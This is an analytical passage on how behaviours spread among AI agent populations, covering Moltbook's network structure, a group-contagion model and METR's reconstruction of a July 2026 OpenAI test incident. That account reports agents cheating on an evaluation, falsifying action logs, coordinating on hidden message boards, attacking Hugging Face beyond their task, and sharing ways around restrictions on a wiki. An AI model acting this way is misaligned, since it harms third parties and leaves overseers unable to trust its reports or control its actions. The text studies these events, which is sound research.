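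The audit therefore shows that toxic posts and toxic replies are correlated, but not that reading toxic posts makes agents more toxic. It also can't provide a transmission probability, because the data leave out agents that read a toxic post and ignored it. A stronger test would compare how agents with the same model and similar descriptions reply to harmless posts before and after they first read a toxic one.

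### What Moltbook's links look like

Moltbook, a social network for agents that opened in January 2026, has more complete public records. *Topological Collapse of Higher-Order Interactions Bottlenecks Collective Intelligence in AI Agent Societies* (Lu, Meng and colleagues, 2026) uses 2.36 million posts and 3.16 million comments from the site's first three months. The site had 1.6 million registered agents, of which about 174,000 posted or commented. No one replied to 93.5% of posts.

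They treated the author of a post and everyone who commented on it within the same hour as one group, and compared these groups with groups of humans. In the table, inequality is 0 if everyone joins the same number of groups and approaches 1 if a few members dominate. Overlap is the share of two members' combined contacts that both have. Equality within groups is 1 if all members of a group are equally active across the network.

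| Network | Inequality of activity | Overlap | Equality within groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moltbook | 0.86 | 0.12 | 0.41 |
| People meeting at a conference | 0.37 | 0.27 | 0.69 |
| Reddit discussions | 0.21 | 0.19 | 0.52 |

Moltbook's groups mostly consisted of one very active agent and commenters who rarely interacted with one another. A behaviour shown by the active agent could therefore reach many others in one step, but a commenter that adopted it would get few responses. This fits with Papadopoulos and colleagues' search of Moltbook posts, which found no clear case of successful spread.

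It is harder to tell whether Moltbook is clustered in the sense used for other networks, because linking everyone in a discussion creates triangles automatically. Ten agents under one post form 120 triangles, even if nine of them read only the post and not one another's comments. Compared with random networks that had the same group sizes and activity levels, Moltbook had fewer closed triangles but more overlap between agents' contacts. The two measures therefore give conflicting results, and neither shows which agents read which posts or comments.

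The site also illustrates the problem of common causes. Of the active agents, 66% were flagged as probable puppet accounts because they showed at least one of four warning signs, mainly very rapid posting or duplicated text. If many of them post the same thing, one operator may have told them to. Lu and colleagues say that removing these accounts makes the structure worse. The average group did shrink from 9.9 agents to 5.5, but inequality in activity also fell, from 0.86 to 0.78.

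### What the group model adds

To estimate what this structure does to spread, Lu and colleagues added a term for group influence to the mean-field equation. With p as the share of adopters and g as the recovery rate, and leaving out a small correction for limited memory, their model is

dp/dt = (1 − p)(b p + b₂Φp²) − g p.

The rate b covers spread through single exposures and already includes the effect of hubs. The p² term covers adoption that needs several adopters in a group. Φ combines the measures of structure, and Lu and colleagues report a value of 0.65 for Moltbook and 1.25 for the conference.

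With g = 1, b = 0.5 and b₂ = 3, a behaviour always dies out at Moltbook's value of Φ. At the conference's value, it dies out if fewer than 20% of agents start with it and otherwise settles at 67%. Φ has little effect while adopters are rare, because p² is tiny. A behaviour that spreads after one exposure takes off whenever b is above g, so a low Φ would not protect against something like the copied cheats in Vaid's teams.

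The evidence for the model comes from simulations, not from a behaviour that spread on Moltbook. In 1,040 runs, 100 simple programmed agents met in pairs or in groups of three or five. When 5% of the agents started with a norm, about 91% ended with it in pairs and 2% in groups of three. When 15% started with it, 97% ended with it in groups of three. Lu and colleagues attribute the sudden jump to group structure, but they also changed the adoption rule. In pairs, one adopter had a 5% chance of converting its partner, while in groups of three an agent adopted the norm only if both others had. The comparison is therefore between simple and complex contagion. The software drew new pairs and groups at random in every round, so these runs had no lasting hubs or clusters.

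The paper predicts that a norm would need the support of more than 30% of Moltbook's agents to spread, and contrasts this with the 6.5% of posts that receive a reply. The reply rate does not measure how many agents have adopted a norm, so the comparison does not show how close Moltbook is to a threshold.

Researchers tested 22 language models with a harmless norm about stating one's confidence. The structural scores barely differed between models, as expected, since the researchers assigned the groups. But under the same conditions, adoption of the norm ranged from almost none with GLM-5 to almost all with GPT-5.4. The choice of model can evidently affect adoption a great deal, even when the links between agents are fixed.

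### The July 2026 incident

The best-documented case of harmful behaviour spreading without a planted source comes from an internal test at OpenAI. In July 2026, the company was testing its models' hacking skills on a benchmark called ExploitGym, with tens of thousands of agents that it meant to keep apart. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reconstructs what the agents did from their messages and written reasoning. According to OpenAI, the agents ran without the safeguards it uses in its products, and the main model was a research prototype that it did not intend to release.

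About 1,200 agents found an unsanctioned message board inside a shared store of software packages. Between July 8 and July 13, they sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, mainly to learn how the benchmark was scored.

Causes common to many of the agents explain much of why the board existed. About 95% of the agents involved ran the same research model. The benchmark's creators estimate that 30–40% of its tasks are impossible to solve as intended, and agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat. OpenAI had in effect tested whether old messages were responsible when it replaced the package store on July 6, which erased an earlier board that agents had been using. Testing resumed on July 7. By the next afternoon, agents were exchanging messages again, and a few hours later another agent, unaware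 of those messages, founded what became the main board.

The agents couldn't have learned to improvise boards by reading the erased messages, but training may have given every session the habit, because the research model was trained while earlier boards were in use. If so, the habit could have moved from the contexts of earlier agents into the weights of later ones. Several researchers told METR that the models had tended to improvise boards since at least May.

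Influence better explains the attack. Early on July 11, one agent found a way to extract data from Hugging Face, and another reproduced the method and posted it on the board. METR followed 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack started. About 20% were taking part when the method was confirmed, and over 90% soon were. They had many different tasks, so their own work doesn't explain why hundreds changed course on the same day. One agent's reasoning shows that it decided to drop another project after the news. METR found that agents recognised the attack as out of scope but joined because they thought it would help the group's search for a cheat, and because they tended to help their peers.

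The falsified records had the same mixture of causes. Many agents wrongly believed that a scorer would read the log of their actions, which gave them their own reason to alter it. At least 20% expressed clear interest in doing so. A few agents developed a working method and shared it on the board, and at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts contain entries that agents falsified with such methods. All the cases METR found were small tests.

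METR could sometimes trace individual steps in the spread of a behaviour. One agent created a personal mailbox on July 9, and nobody used it. About five hours later, a second agent had the same idea, apparently independently, because the main list of messages had become too long. A third mailbox appeared later, and within minutes another agent inspected it and wrote in its reasoning that it would use the new convention. Anyone who only counted mailboxes would have credited the first agent with starting a trend it probably had no part in.

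Many agents also joined in response to orders. Agents divided the work, and one coordinator sent about 10% of all assignments while it was active. METR sampled 30 agents at random and found that 9 had received work from this coordinator, directly or through other agents. Some agents risked failing their own tasks by running experiments to gain information for the others. Models in which agents copy whoever earns the highest payoff would not predict this risk-taking.

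The 90% figure describes agents that had already found the board and stayed, most of them looking for ways to cheat, so it is not a transmission probability for agents in general. METR's transcripts came from searches for agents that had used the board or taken part in the intrusion, so they include no comparison group of similar agents that never saw the board. METR also could not rerun the agents, because OpenAI had deactivated the research model. It had to estimate when individual actions happened and leave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved, which made errors that the investigators took some time to notice.

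### Why a shared board is close to well-mixed

Like the shared record in Vaid's teams, the board let any agent read any post, so a discovery could reach everyone in one step. Clustering can't slow the spread, even though the clustering coefficient is 1, the maximum, because no agent is more than one step from the source. A mean-field model is therefore a better starting point than a model of local spread.

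Growth soon fell below what a simple chain of recruitment would produce. Three hours after the first message, 53 agents had posted, and after six hours 76 had. If every poster had kept drawing in others at the initial rate, the number would have passed 2,000 by then. Agents usually found the board by looking through the same package store, so fewer were probably still about to find it. Many more arrived when OpenAI launched further batches on July 10 and 11. The number of new adopters therefore depends partly on how many agents an operator starts, which the basic equation leaves out.

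Agents can also be exposed to posts on a board after the agents that wrote them have stopped. In the early hours of July 12, a large share of the agents shut down at once, including all eleven that METR's analysis had identified as the most important coordinators of the attack. METR could not establish why. Activity fell sharply, but the posts remained. A later group of agents rediscovered the board and adopted a method of signing messages that the earlier group had introduced. Stopping an adopter therefore does not end its influence unless the operator also removes what it wrote.

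The agents mixed unevenly. About 39% of the messages that METR could classify, excluding files, named a particular recipient, although others could read them. Agents with identical tasks formed teams, and coordinators had far more influence than most agents. A model that correctly lets every agent read everything would still omit these differences if it gave every agent equal influence.

This openness also makes the response curve hard to measure. As the attack grew, nearly all the agents could see more participants and better results at the same time, so it is hard to tell from the data whether one convincing message was enough or whether agents waited for a crowd. Researchers with the full logs could compare agents that had read the July 11 announcement with agents that were active at the same time but had not yet opened it.

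In a separate episode, agents used a public wiki as a similar meeting place. Wu and colleagues cite a reconstruction of edits to a site called DSEWiki, which found about 18,000 posts from agents that identified themselves as OpenAI systems. The agents exchanged answers and ways around restrictions, and OpenAI has acknowledged that its agents used a public wiki as a message board. A few agents could have written most of the posts, so the number of agents can't be inferred from the number of posts. An edit history records the order in which agents posted a trick, but not whether the later agents had read the earlier posts or whether other agents read the page without copying anything.
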